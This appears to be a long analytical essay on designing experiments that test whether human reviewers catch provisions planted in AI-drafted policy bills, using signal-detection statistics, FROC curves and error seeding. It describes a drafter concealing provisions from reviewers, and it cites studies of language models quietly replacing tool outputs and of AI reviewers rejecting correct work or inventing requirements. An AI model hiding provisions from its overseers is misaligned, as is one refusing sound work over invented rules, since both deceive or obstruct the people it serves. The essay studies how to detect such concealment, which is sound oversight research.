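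The political scientist Arthur Lupia has complained that research on voter competence neglects whether people would change their positions if they knew more. *How Arthur Lupia Changed My Mind*, a post on an economist's blog, Bet On It, calls the complaint bizarre and points to a large literature that estimates how people would think if they were better informed. Asking voters to keep or switch their vote at least answers Lupia's question directly.

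Other criticisms apply more directly to the method. The survey version needs experts to place the candidates, and experts can disagree or be biased. In the experimental version, people may keep their vote because they don't like admitting a mistake. According to Rutgers University's profile *Richard Lau*, the researchers tried to counter this by encouraging participants to change their minds, and about 70% kept their vote. The encouragement may also have pushed some people to switch. The method also takes everyone's values as given, so it counts a bigot's vote for the most bigoted candidate as correct.

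A ratification experiment could copy the procedure. Reviewers vote on the draft, read a plain description of the planted provision, and vote again. A reviewer who switches from approval to veto has missed something by her own standard. This scores each reviewer individually, but it has the same problem of people sticking to their first answer. Experimenters can avoid this by giving different people different versions of the draft.

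### Three groups of reviewers

Suppose experimenters randomly assign reviewers to three groups. The clean group reads the deposit bill without the line about fees. The hidden group reads it with the line placed among the definitions. The disclosed group reads the same text as the hidden group, plus a short note explaining what the line does.

| Group | Approve the draft |
|---|---|
| Clean | 82% |
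| Hidden | 80% |
| Disclosed | 50% |

In the clean group, 18% veto the bill for reasons unrelated to the clause. Comparing the other groups with this one removes those objections from the calculation. Full information about the clause would have lowered approval of the draft by 82 − 50 = 32 points, while the hidden clause lowered it by 82 − 80 = 2 points.

share of informed objection expressed = (clean − hidden) / (clean − disclosed) = 2 / 32 ≈ 6%

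If hiding the clause had made no difference, the hidden group would have voted like the disclosed group and the share would have been 100%. It was 6%, so the vote showed very little of the objection that many reviewers would have had if they had known about the clause. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide whether the clause was harmful.

The ratio describes the group and doesn't show which reviewers noticed the line. The two points may come from reviewers who understood the line, or from others who found the definitions odd and vetoed the bill to be safe.

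The share is also very uncertain in small samples. With 100 reviewers per group, the two points represent two people. If three more reviewers in the hidden group had vetoed the bill, the share would be 16%, and if three fewer had, it would be −3%. The table gives 95% confidence intervals from Fieller's method, which is designed for ratios of two uncertain quantities. The calculation assumes that each person reviews one draft and that the approval rates come out exactly as above.

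| Reviewers per group | Share expressed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | −64% to 50% |
| 100 | 6% | −35% to 37% |
| 1,000 | 6% | −5% to 16% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 1% to 11% |

A negative share would mean that the hidden clause made the draft more popular, and the study would need about 3,000 reviewers per group to rule that out. With only 100 per group, the upper limit on the share is 37%, which is enough to conclude that most of the informed objection went unexpressed.

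Experimenters can get more verdicts by having each person review several drafts. For example, 100 reviewers who each see one version of 20 different drafts produce 2,000 verdicts, or about 667 for each of the three versions. But verdicts from the same person tend to resemble each other, as do verdicts on the same draft, so the analysis has to allow for this.

The ratio becomes useless when disclosure hardly matters. If 78% of the disclosed group had approved, the clause would have lowered approval by 4 points when disclosed and 2 when hidden. The ratio would be 50%, but with any sample of practical size, the estimate could come out at almost any value. A study should therefore always report the two differences along with the ratio.

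### Slant, hindsight and harm that reviewers accept

The disclosed group's votes depend on how the experimenters word the note. They could write that landlords will be able to keep a deposit by calling it a fee, or that fees in the lease, such as cleaning charges, are not deposits. Both are accurate. Suppose approval is 45% after the first wording and 65% after the second. The share of informed objection expressed would be 2/37, or 5%, with the first and 2/17, or 12%, with the second. In this example, the slant doubles the result but doesn't change the conclusion that reviewers missed most of what they would have objected to. It could easily change a comparison between two clauses if their notes slanted in different directions.

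The best fix is for both sides to agree on the note. A tenants' lawyer and a landlords' lawyer could write it together before anyone votes. Oregon does something similar for ballot measures, where a committee of two supporters, two opponents and a fifth member writes the explanation that voters receive. If the two lawyers can't agree, the experimenters can show each side's version to a separate group of reviewers and report both results. They should also check whether reviewers understood the note, since a confusing note would leave the clause hidden.

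Hindsight is a separate problem, because a note that singles out one line from several pages suggests that something is wrong with it, even if the wording is neutral. Calling the line "hidden" strengthens that suggestion. Experimenters can instead describe several provisions, most of them routine, in the same tone.

They can also measure the effect with a fourth group, which reads the clean draft with a note about a harmless line. If 76% of this group approve, singling out a line lowers approval by 6 points by itself. Assuming the two effects add up, about 26 of the 32 points would be due to what the line on fees does, and the share expressed would be 2/26, or 8%.

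Greene's statement about the moratorium may have this weakness too. She was looking back at one section of a long bill she had already voted for. Reviewers in a disclosed group at least learn about the clause before they vote.

The third objection is the most serious, because better wording can't answer it. If reviewers accept a harmful clause after full disclosure, it counts as harmless under the informed-objection standard. For example, reviewers from the fifty states might not mind the earlier definition of "state" that leaves out the District of Columbia, and approval might fall only from 82% to 81% when they learn of it. By that standard, there would be almost nothing to catch, even though the District's residents would lose the programme.

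It helps to recruit reviewers from each group a bill affects and to report each group's votes separately. For example, half the reviewers of the deposit bill could be tenants and half could be landlords.

| Group | Tenants approve | Landlords approve | All approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| Hidden | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Disclosed | 10% | 90% | 50% |

After disclosure, the draft loses 74 points among tenants and gains 10 among landlords. The overall loss of 32 points averages these opposite reactions, and a bill whose gains and losses cancelled out would show no overall loss. Reporting each group separately solves this problem only for groups in the study. If the District's residents aren't among the reviewers, their objection won't appear in the results, and somebody has to judge the harm to them directly.

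### Agreement about what a text does

These standards are an improvement only if people agree more readily about a clause's effect than about its merits. Some evidence that they do comes from research on AI agents. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) had language models solve arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong number. A model might use the wrong number, might notice the error and recalculate, or might carry on with the right number without comment, which the researchers called a quiet replacement.

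Two annotators, who couldn't see the automatic labels or each other's, examined records of 60 calculator errors. They judged which number the model had used afterwards and whether this was a quiet replacement. Where both gave a definite answer, they agreed on the number in 32 of 35 cases (91%) and on whether it was a quiet replacement in 24 of 42 (57%). Cohen's κ for the second question was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

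The same annotators also read 40 complete records. They agreed on whether the final answer was correct in all 40, but on whether the model had verified its work in only 30 (κ = 0.29).

An unclear definition explains part of the gap. In eight of the 18 disagreements about quiet replacement, the model had repeated the same calculation. The researchers' definition excluded such cases, but one annotator accepted them. Without those eight cases, agreement would have been 24 of 34, or 71%. Clearer instructions would probably help with policy drafts as well. For example, experimenters could specify whether a clause that only fills a gap counts as departing from the mandate.

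This was a small study of arithmetic with two annotators. Reading a number from a record is much easier than working out what a statute does, which judges disagreed about in *Yates*. The gap between agreement on effects and agreement on characterisations may therefore be smaller for legal text. Still, a gap like this fits the Supreme Court's observation in the TSC case, where the disputes were mostly about what the facts meant to a shareholder.

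### One clause under five tests

The standards can give different results for the same clause. Suppose the experimenters plant a line that requires landlords to keep deposits in a separate account, and a definition that limits "account" to accounts at state-chartered banks. The line reads like a safeguard for tenants, but together with the definition it also takes business away from national banks.

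Approval is 82% without the clause, 82% with it hidden and 81% with it disclosed. Most people in the disclosed group say they gave the bank rule real weight. Some like the protected account, others dislike the favour to state banks, and the two reactions almost cancel out. A reviewer in the hidden group approves the draft without noticing the definition.

| Test | What the experimenters find | Is the approval a miss? |
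|---|---|---|
| Planter's brief | The reviewer can't describe the bank rule | Yes |
| Mandate | The mandate doesn't mention banks, and the bill works without the rule | Yes |
| Single subject | The rule concerns rental deposits | No |
| Materiality | Most informed reviewers gave the rule real weight | Yes |
| Informed objection | Told about the rule, this reviewer would still approve | No |

The last answer would be yes for another reviewer, who dislikes the favour to state banks enough to veto the bill. The experimenters can't tell from the three approval rates how many such reviewers there are, because support from people who like the protected account offsets those reviewers' vetoes. To find out, they would have to tell the hidden group about the rule afterwards and let them vote again.

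## Which response counts as a catch when reviewers can only approve or veto?

A reviewer may veto the deposit bill because she thinks thirty days is too short, without reading the clause about fees. Another may understand the clause, dislike it, and approve the bill anyway because he thinks tenants need the deadline. A study that records only verdicts would count the first reviewer as having caught the clause and the second as having overlooked it. To avoid these errors, the experimenters have to record more than the verdict and then decide which response to call a catch.

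### From noticing to vetoing

Before vetoing a draft because of a planted provision, a reviewer has to notice something odd, find the clause responsible, understand what it does and object to that effect. She then has to decide that her objection outweighs the benefits of the rest of the draft. A reviewer can stop at any of these steps, and each step needs its own measure.

| Step | Possible measure | Main weakness |
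|---|---|---|
| Notice | Eye tracking, or asking whether anything seemed odd | Eyes can rest on a line that the reader doesn't take in |
| Locate | Highlighting | Reviewers can highlight far too much |
| Understand | A written explanation, or comprehension questions | A question can give away the answer |
| Object | Asking what the reviewer would remove if she could | Asking may prompt an objection she didn't have |
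| Veto because of it | The verdict with a written reason | The stated reason may not be the real one |

Noticing is the easiest step to test, and some police departments already test it. Draft One, a product of the body-camera maker Axon, writes police reports from recorded conversations and inserts errors that officers have to find and delete. WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* describes a demonstration in which one such error cleared the main suspect because of an alibi "involving a time loop". Deleting that sentence shows that the officer read the report, but it is weak evidence that the officer would spot a plausible mistake. The line about fees is closer to a plausible mistake, since a reviewer can read all of it and see nothing odd.

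Written explanations test understanding better than votes do, but somebody has to score them. A reviewer who writes "The definition of deposit looks loose" may have worked out the loophole, or may think all definitions are loose. A sensible rule would require reviewers to explain who gains and how. Scorers could then check the explanation against the planter's brief without knowing how the reviewer voted.

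### Four detection rates from 100 reviewers

Suppose 100 reviewers read a bill that raises a local sales tax to pay for buses. The experimenters have planted a clause that lets the transport agency spend any "surplus" on its own offices, and a definition of "surplus" that covers most of the new money. Sixty reviewers veto the bill. When asked to mark anything that worries them, 35 mark the clause, and 20 describe its effect correctly. Only 15 give that effect as their reason for vetoing the bill.

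A paper could report 60%, 35%, 20% or 15% as "the detection rate", and each would be accurate under some definition. The 60% is the least informative because at least 25 of the vetoes it counts came from reviewers who never pointed to the clause, many of whom probably vetoed the draft just because they dislike the tax.

If each smaller group belongs to the larger one, the other figures show where reviewers dropped out. Sixty-five never located the clause. Fifteen located it but misread it, perhaps as permission to save money for next year. Five understood it, but it didn't lead them to veto. These five may have wanted the buses enough to accept the new offices, or they may have had no objection to the offices. Only a question about their informed objection would distinguish these two reasons. For the reviewers as a whole, a tool that draws attention to definitions would probably help more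 than advice to be tougher.

The 20% figure seems best for measuring how often the concealment failed, and the 15% figure for measuring how often reviewers used their veto against the clause. A study should report both, along with the raw veto rate.

Stated reasons need checking because people can misreport why they voted as they did. Suppose another 100 reviewers read the bus bill without the planted clause and 48 of them veto it. The clause then raised vetoes by 12 points. If it changed only the votes of reviewers who blamed it, about three of those 15 would have vetoed the bill anyway. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point difference is about −2 to 26, so the comparison can correct the stated reasons only roughly.

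The study also has to define false alarms the same way as hits. If only the 15 vetoes that cite the clause count as hits, but all 48 vetoes of the clean bill count as false alarms, the reviewers appear to do much worse than guessing.

| Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Any veto, 60% | Any veto, 48% | 0.30 |
| Veto citing the planted clause, 15% | Any veto, 48% | −0.99 |
| Veto citing the planted clause, 15% | Veto citing an imagined hidden effect, 4% | 0.71 |

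The middle row is a mistake. The last row is based on the assumption that four reviewers vetoed the clean bill because they misread an innocent clause.

### Hits against false marks

Highlighting has a loophole, because a reviewer who highlights the whole draft locates every planted clause. Similarly, a radiologist could circle every shadow on a scan and never miss a tumour. The usual solution is the free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of low-dose CT scans, defines the vertical axis as the share of lesions that readers locate, up to a maximum of 1, and the horizontal axis as the average number of false marks per case, which has no upper limit. Each confidence level contributes a point to the curve.

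For policy drafts, planted clauses take the place of lesions. Suppose a reviewer reads 40 drafts of 40 clauses each, and 20 of the drafts contain one planted clause. She marks whatever worries her and says whether she is certain, fairly sure or suspicious about each mark.

| Marks counted | Planted clauses located | False marks | Share located | False marks per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain only | 8 | 4 | 40% | 0.1 |
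| Certain or fairly sure | 12 | 20 | 60% | 0.5 |
| All her marks | 15 | 80 | 75% | 2.0 |
| If she marked every clause | 20 | 1,580 | 100% | 39.5 |

The second row covers 32 marks on 1,600 clauses. Random marking at that rate would find about 2% of the planted clauses, so her 60% is far above chance.

The curve also allows a fairer comparison between reviewers. Say a second reviewer locates 14 of the 20 clauses, or 70%, with 60 false marks, or 1.5 per draft. A straight line between the first reviewer's second and third points passes through the same spot, so he appears to be about as skilled as she is and to have exceeded her 60% only because he is readier to mark things.

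*Extracolonic Findings* also uses a variant called the alternative FROC curve, which counts only the most confident false mark on each case, so five false marks on a draft count as one. This may suit ratification better, because a reviewer needs only one imagined loophole to veto a good draft.

Experimenters must also decide how close a mark has to be to its target to count as a hit. *Investigation of viewing procedures for interpretation of breast tomosynthesis image volumes* counted a mark if it fell within 1.5 degrees of visual angle from the lesion's edge and no more than three image slices above or below it. Distance is less useful in a statute, where a planted provision can depend on two lines that are pages apart. In the bus bill, the spending clause looks harmless unless it is read with the definition of "surplus". A mark on either could reasonably count as locating the provision,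 as long as the reviewer hasn't marked the whole page.

Some studies require a correct description as well. In *Dual-energy contrast-enhanced digital mammography*, readers got credit for a lesion only if they marked the right quarter of the breast and named a type of finding consistent with the true one. A similar rule for the bus bill would credit the 20 reviewers who described the effect, but not the other 15 who pointed to the clause.

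Location scores may also depend less on how willing people are to object than veto rates do. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, radiologists first recalled as many women for further tests as they wished, then had to limit recalls to 15% and 10% of cases. The limits significantly changed the share of cancer cases they recalled (p = 0.002), but not the share of individual lesions they located (p = 0.371). The share of lesions located may still have changed, and another location score, calculated per case, did change significantly. Still, if experimenters pressure reviewers to veto less, the raw veto rate should change more than the reviewers' ability to find clauses.

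### A clause the House caught and passed

Reviewers can complete every step except the veto, as most House Republicans did in November 2025. The Senate had passed a bill to end the 43-day federal government shutdown. Senate Majority Leader John Thune had added a section in the final hours before passage, according to PBS News' *House votes to repeal new law that allows senators to sue government* (2025). The section let senators sue the government for $500,000 each time investigators obtained their phone records or other data without telling them. It applied retroactively to 2022, so it covered senators whose records the FBI had examined in 2023 while investigating attempts to overturn the 2020 election.

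House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said House leaders hadn't known about the section when Thune added it (NOTUS, *House Unanimously Votes to Repeal Senators' Ability to Sue the Government*). But the House found it before voting. In the House debate (Congressional Record, 2025), Republican Chip Roy said he and Austin Scott immediately raised it in the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the House may consider. Joe Morelle, a Democrat, said the committee's Republicans then rejected an attempt to let the House vote on removing it. PBS News reported that Republicans threatened to derail the bill until Speaker Mike Johnson promised them a separate vote on repeal. By Morelle's count, all but two Republicans then voted for the bill.

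A week later the House voted 426 to 0 for repeal, according to the House Republican Cloakroom (2025). Thune conceded to reporters that complaints about the process were legitimate, but defended the section as a way to hold the government accountable. Senator Lindsey Graham, who planned to use the section, blocked several attempts to repeal it in the Senate, as Fox News reported. In January 2026, with another shutdown deadline approaching, the House attached the repeal to a $1.2 trillion funding package. The Senate had to either accept the repeal, which some senators disliked, or delay the funding. It passed the package, and the president signed it on 3 February, according to Rep. John Rose's *'Corruption, not Accountability'* (2026).

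If only verdicts are scored, the November vote was a miss, like Greene's vote for the bill containing the AI moratorium. Greene didn't know about the moratorium, so reading the bill more carefully would have helped her. In November, these members knew about the right to sue. More careful reading wouldn't have helped Scott, who called the provision probably the most "self-serving piece of language" he had seen in office but still thought it right to reopen the government.

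The unanimous repeal vote is fairly weak evidence of how strongly members objected in November, because by then voting against the section had no downside for them. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called the vote "for show", since Thune hadn't agreed to take up the repeal. The earlier threat to derail the bill is better evidence. That threat secured the promise of a repeal vote, which shows that a veto can have some effect without being used, but reviewers in a ratification experiment can't bargain like this.

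The House could also have done more than vote yes or no. Morelle argued that it could have struck the section and sent the bill back to the Senate. That would have prolonged the shutdown until the Senate agreed, so members who wanted the government open that day faced something close to a ratification vote.

In most experiments, a veto has no consequences for the reviewer, so reviewers may veto a flawed draft that a legislature would pass. Experimenters could tell half of the reviewers that the buses will stop on Friday unless the bill passes, and ask everyone afterwards what they would have removed. If both groups name the planted clause equally often but the group told about the buses vetoes less, the difference comes from the consequences of a veto.

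### Judging a text and acting on it

*Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) compared people's judgments about emails with their decisions about how to act on them. In an online scenario, participants decided whether an email was phishing in the detection task and what to do with it in the behaviour task. One experiment varied the order of the two tasks, and another varied which task participants performed. Performance differed between detection and behaviour.

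People behaved cautiously, but they were poor enough at telling phishing from genuine email that they remained vulnerable. The House had the opposite problem, since it identified the section and passed it anyway. Deleting a genuine email usually does little damage, while rejecting a funding bill can keep the government shut, so the gap between judging and acting may be quite different for policy drafts. But researchers who ask "Does this draft contain a hidden clause?" shouldn't present the answers as an estimate of how often people would veto.

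Experimenters can practically record both a reviewer's suspicion and their verdict. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, built a 40-email task in which people say how malicious each message seems and whether they would keep it, trash it or seek further information. Reviewers in a ratification experiment can't seek further information, so they must approve or veto even when a suspicion is unresolved. Asking them after the verdict what they wanted to ask the drafter would recover some of those suspicions.

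Police supervisors can refuse approval more easily than a legislature can, because an officer can correct a report and resubmit it. Even so, lower ratings didn't lead to fewer approvals in an experiment by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues. They recruited 92 reviewers ranked sergeant or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of almost 22 years, and collected 354 evaluations of 80 reports. Twenty of the reports came from Draft One, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation. The reviewers didn't know which ones, and guessed no better than chance.

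Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038), a difference Adams describes as roughly a fall from the 50th to the 36th percentile. Yet they approved about 22% of reports in both groups. The ACLU interprets the ratings as a sign that experienced managers aren't fooled by AI writing. Adams and colleagues emphasize a failure of oversight, because supervisors also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete and approved them anyway. The two interpretations differ mainly in whether a low rating alone counts as a catch.

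The evidence for a gap between ratings and approvals is weaker than it looks. Accuracy was one of six ratings, and its p-value of 0.038 would not be significant after a strict correction for six comparisons. All six estimates were lower for AI-assisted reports, and the team gives a p-value of 0.031 for that pattern, but ratings of the same report tend to be correlated, so the six aren't independent evidence. The approval rates are also imprecise. If AI-assisted reports made up a quarter of the evaluations, as they did of the reports, the difference in approval has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a real fall from 22% to 13% could easily have gone undetected.

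### Asking without giving the answer away

The questions that separate these steps can also alert reviewers. A reviewer who reads "Can the agency spend the new money on its offices?" before voting knows exactly where to look, so the clause is no longer hidden. Experimenters should therefore collect the verdict first and not allow changes to it. They can then ask for reasons in the reviewer's own words, then for highlighting, and leave comprehension questions until last. Those questions should cover several routine provisions as well as the planted one.

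With this order, reviewers can still find the hidden clause after they vote. A reviewer who vetoed the bus bill over the tax may notice the clause about offices only when she rereads the bill for the highlighting task. She would be one of the 35 who pointed to it, although it played no part in her vote. Taking the text away after the vote prevents this, but then the study partly measures memory. Reviewers could instead highlight as they read, but asking them to do so suggests that there is something to find.

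In the phishing study, neither the order of the two tasks nor a notice about how many emails were phishing affected performance, which is somewhat reassuring. But unlike the question of whether an email is phishing, a comprehension question about a clause points reviewers to a particular part of the text.

Reviewers who judge several drafts will also learn what to look for in later drafts from the questions about the first. The experimenters can save the detailed questions for the last draft, or randomly choose some reviewers to give only verdicts throughout. If 60% of the questioned reviewers veto the later drafts with planted clauses and 45% of the others do, the questions probably account for much of the difference, and 45% is the better estimate of how often reviewers veto such drafts when nobody questions them.

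## What does it mean when reviewers veto a draft with nothing planted in it?

In the bus example, 48 of 100 reviewers vetoed the version of the bill that had no planted clause. A reviewer who thinks sales taxes fall hardest on the poor has a good reason to veto a bill that raises one, and would do so even if she knew the bill hid nothing. The usual scoring table counts all 48 vetoes as false alarms, so experimenters have to sort them by reason before they can say how often reviewers raise false alarms.

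### Sorting the vetoes

For the deposit bill, a coding scheme could look like this.

| Reason for the veto | What the reviewer might write | False alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes the policy | "The state should leave leases alone" | No |
| Found a real flaw nobody planted | "Section 4 cites a section 9 that doesn't exist" | No |
| Misread the text | "Landlords who miss the deadline keep the money" (they don't) | Yes |
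| Couldn't follow the text | "I can't tell who counts as a tenant" | Count separately |
| Distrusts the drafter | "An AI wrote this, so no" | Count separately |
| Gives no usable reason | "Bad bill" | Count separately |

A reviewer who vetoes the draft because they oppose the policy is rejecting the mandate, which the draft may carry out perfectly. A reviewer who vetoes it over a real flaw has done the job well, and even drafts with nothing planted in them will have such flaws if AI-drafted bills are as error-prone as House lawyers report. A veto is clearly a false alarm when it is based on something the text doesn't do.

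The last three rows are harder to classify. Reviewers can't question the drafter, so refusing a text they can't follow may be sensible. Distrust may also be sensible if the drafter has hidden things before. But a reviewer who vetoes everything an AI wrote isn't telling one draft from another, so her vetoes hold up good drafts without showing that she can detect hidden provisions. It seems best to report the false-alarm rate both with and without the vetoes in these three rows.

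The people who code the reasons shouldn't know which version a reviewer read. They should also record every reason a reviewer gives, because someone who opposes deposit rules may have spotted the loophole as well. After the verdict, experimenters can ask what change, if any, would have led the reviewer to approve the draft. Someone who opposes the policy will usually say nothing would.

AI reviewers also reject sound work for several reasons. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 language models 114 pairs of modules written in a chip-design language. Both modules in a pair had the same specification, but one was correct and the other had a bug. Each model saw one module at a time and judged whether it met the specification. The models rejected correct modules in 325 of 1,368 judgments and missed bugs in 59 of 1,368. In some of the wrong rejections, the model misapplied the rules of the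 language. In others, it invented a requirement that wasn't in the specification or objected to the style of valid code. Policy reviewers may similarly invent a requirement, for example by faulting the deposit bill for not capping rents when the mandate didn't require a cap.

### A hit rate of 70% that means little

Suppose 100 reviewers read the deposit bill with the line about fees, and 70% veto it. Another 100 read the same bill without the line, and 55% veto it. The 70% hit rate is then weaker evidence that reviewers caught the line, because more than half veto the bill even when the line isn't there.

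d′ = z(70%) − z(55%) = 0.524 − 0.126 ≈ 0.40

c = −½ (0.524 + 0.126) ≈ −0.33

A d′ of 0.40 is low. If reviewers with this sensitivity saw one draft of each kind and had to pick the one with the planted provision, they would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also lean towards objecting. If the planted provision never turned a veto into an approval, 55 of the 70 vetoes would have happened without it. With 100 reviewers per group, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference is about 2 to 28 points.

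A hit rate can reveal little on its own, as Mahmud's results show. GPT-4.1 missed slightly fewer bugs than Claude Haiku 5.5 (1.8% versus 3.5%), but it also rejected 59% of the correct modules, while Haiku rejected 1.8%. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy modules buggy but explained the actual defect in only 41% of them.

However, d′ can also mislead when reviewers veto for reasons of their own. Suppose a second team vetoes 20% of drafts with the line and 5% without it. The difference is again 15 points, but d′ is now 0.80, twice the first team's. Yet the line changed the verdicts of only 15 of the 95 people in the second team who would otherwise have approved (16%), compared with 15 of 45 in the first (33%). If every veto comes from suspicion of the text, the first team is just quicker to object, and d′ ranks the teams correctly. But if the first team has more opponents of the policy,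 its other members may be the better readers. The reviewers' reasons can show which case applies, which their verdicts alone can't.

| Main reason for the veto | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes the policy | 22 | 20 |
| Real flaw nobody planted | 6 | 5 |
| The line about fees | – | 20 |
| Misread the text | 9 | 8 |
| Couldn't follow the text | 12 | 13 |
| Distrusts the drafter | 4 | 3 |
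| No usable reason | 2 | 1 |
| All vetoes | 55 | 70 |

If a hit is a veto that cites the planted line and a false alarm is a veto based on a misreading, the rates are 20% and 9%. d′ is then 0.50, close to the first result, but c rises from −0.33 to 1.09. These reviewers veto readily but seldom suspect that a text has unstated effects, so it would be a mistake to advise them to be less suspicious on the basis of the raw verdicts.

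A broader definition counts every veto except those based on policy or on a real unplanted flaw. The hit rate is then 45% and the false-alarm rate 27%, which gives d′ = 0.49 and c = 0.37. The choice of definition hardly affects how well these reviewers seem to tell the drafts apart, but it strongly affects how cautious they seem.

### Voting no on what is hard to follow

In this example, 12 people vetoed the clean bill because they couldn't follow it. Research on referendums suggests that real voters do this too. In *Complex Ballot Propositions, Individual Voting Behavior, and Status quo Bias*, Hessami and Resnjanskij (2018) studied 223 Swiss federal referendums from 1981 to 2010. They measured each proposition's complexity by the number of words used to explain and debate it in the government's official booklet, and compared this with surveys of 700 to 1,000 eligible voters after each vote.

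They estimate that raising a proposition's complexity from the 10th to the 90th percentile, or from roughly 900 to 2,300 words, would lower approval by 5.6 percentage points, which would have defeated a further 12% of the propositions. The effect was similar among voters who hadn't used the booklet, so the booklet's length probably doesn't explain it. Voters who said they found it hard to form an opinion were 4.7 points more likely to vote no.

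Complexity wasn't randomly assigned to these propositions, so complex ones may differ from simple ones in other ways. A proposition that takes 2,300 words to explain may also change more, and people may dislike large changes. Hessami and Resnjanskij controlled for the policy area and checked whether voters saw complex propositions as more important, but these checks can't rule out every such difference.

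Complexity also kept people from voting, especially those inclined to vote no. Hessami and Resnjanskij calculate that ignoring this would overstate the effect of complexity on referendum results by almost half. In the United States, *Ballot Question Readability and Roll-Off* (Reilly and Richey, 2011) found that voters skipped ballot questions more often when they were hard to read. Reviewers in a ratification experiment can't skip a draft, so some who would have abstained may veto it instead. Experimenters could ask reviewers after the verdict whether they would have preferred to abstain.

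Experiments avoid the problem of different content by keeping the policy the same. *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording* (Barber, Gordon and colleagues) randomly varied the wording of five ballot measures affecting minority rights. Support shifted by 5 to 8 points, most among the least informed people. The experiment tested framing, though, not difficulty. *All or Nothing* (2026), a preprint that used real measures from 2022, found a negativity bias in how people combine their views of several provisions into one vote. The bias was strongest on the most complex and least polarized issue. If this carries over to bills, one disliked provision can lead a reviewer to veto a draft whose other provisions they support.

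The Center for Civic Design's *What we know about writing ballot questions that give voters confidence* reports that people often worry that complex ballot text is meant to trick them. Vetoing an unclear draft may therefore be a crude defence against concealment. It would stop provisions hidden in tangled prose, but not the line about fees, which is short and easy to read.

Some of the 15 points in the matched pair could therefore come from extra difficulty rather than what the line does. Judging by the Swiss figures, one more sentence among the definitions probably matters little, but a planted provision that works through several cross-references could matter more. Experimenters can control for this by putting a harmless provision of the same length and difficulty into the clean version.

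### Flaws nobody planted

Suppose the deposit bill accidentally sets two deadlines for returning the money. In a matched pair, the mistake appears in both versions, so it doesn't favour either. But if a reviewer vetoes because of the deadlines, we can't tell whether the line about fees would have changed her verdict.

Having lawyers screen and correct the drafts before the study is worthwhile, but one screening won't be enough. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, compiled a list of 2,457 bugs that programmers had fixed in 20 software projects. When an AI agent and a person separately checked the same 100 entries for mistakes, the agent rejected 17 and the person 12, but they rejected only six of the same entries. Screening should also cover the planted clauses. Mahmud found six supposedly buggy modules that worked as well as the correct ones, and these accounted for half of the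 bugs the models had seemed to miss. Too much screening may also make a planted provision stand out more than it would in a real bill, because the draft would have no ordinary mistakes.

Experimenters can also have others check the flags after reviewers raise them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did this with AI systems that review scientific papers. They inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 papers and also had the systems review clean copies. Adjudicators, mostly AI models, sorted each flag on a clean copy into confirmed, false or ambiguous. One system, Skepthical, raised 106 flags on 15 clean astrophysics papers, and the adjudicators judged only 2.8% of them clearly false. A study that treated every flag on a clean copy as a false alarm would have counted all 106 against Skepthical.

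That 2.8% is a share of flags, so it isn't comparable to a false-alarm rate, which is a share of drafts. A share of flags can also rise even when there are fewer false flags. With a more detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 raised fewer false flags on machine-learning papers (9 instead of 12), but its total number of flags fell more steeply (from 131 to 69), so the share that was false rose from 9% to 13%.

Adjudicators of policy drafts should decide both whether each flagged flaw is real and whether it is serious enough to justify a veto. Paina and colleagues had AI agents search the same software projects for bugs. Less than 9% of the agents' reports matched the programmers' list, but a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of a sample of the unmatched reports as real bugs. They also estimate that, at the current pace, the programmers would leave more than two-thirds of the valid bugs unfixed for at least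 ten years. Some of these bugs may be hard to notice, but others probably aren't worth fixing. Similarly, a wrong section number in a bill can be a real flaw but too minor to justify a veto.

Adjudication doesn't reveal flaws that no reviewer flagged. Experimenters can estimate how many there are with error seeding, which Harlan Mills of IBM proposed for software in the early 1970s. They add known errors to the text and assume that reviewers find natural and seeded errors at the same rate.

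estimated natural errors = natural errors found × (errors seeded / seeded errors found)

Suppose experimenters seed a set of drafts with 20 ordinary drafting errors, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 12 natural errors. The estimated total is 12 × 20/15 = 16 natural errors, so about four remain undetected.

The formula depends on seeded and natural errors being equally easy to find. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested this with 17 programs that independent programmers had written to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions, each with one seeded error, and measured how long the programs ran before they failed. Seeded and natural errors were about equally hard to locate overall, but the difficulty of individual errors varied widely. Occasionally a seeded error corrected a natural one.

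Later work mostly finds that seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found this for fuzzers, programs that search for bugs by feeding software large numbers of unusual inputs. In *BugPilot* (2025), AI agents that deliberately inserted bugs typically produced far simpler ones than real programmers do, and bugs that agents introduced by accident while adding a feature were harder. Mahmud tested models on artificial and real bugs in the same 42 chip designs, and they missed 9 of 504 artificial bugs and 28 of 504 real ones. Applied to those results, Mills's formula would predict about nine missed real bugs, a third of the true number.

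Planted provisions would probably bias the estimate in the other direction, because the people who write them want reviewers to miss them. If reviewers found only 4 of 20 planted provisions and the same 12 natural errors, the formula would give 60 natural errors instead of 16. To estimate ordinary flaws, experimenters should therefore seed ordinary flaws, such as wrong citations and contradictory deadlines, and estimate each type separately.

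### What a wrong veto costs

Some vetoes will still be mistakes after this sorting. How many are acceptable depends on how much harm they do compared with a missed provision. If 1% of 10,000 drafts contain a planted provision, reviewers with the 80% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate from the first example stop 80 of the 100 planted provisions and miss 20. They also veto 990 of the 9,900 unplanted drafts. M is the harm from a missed provision, and V is the harm from a wrongly vetoed draft.

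cost of approving everything = 100M

cost of review = 20M + 990V

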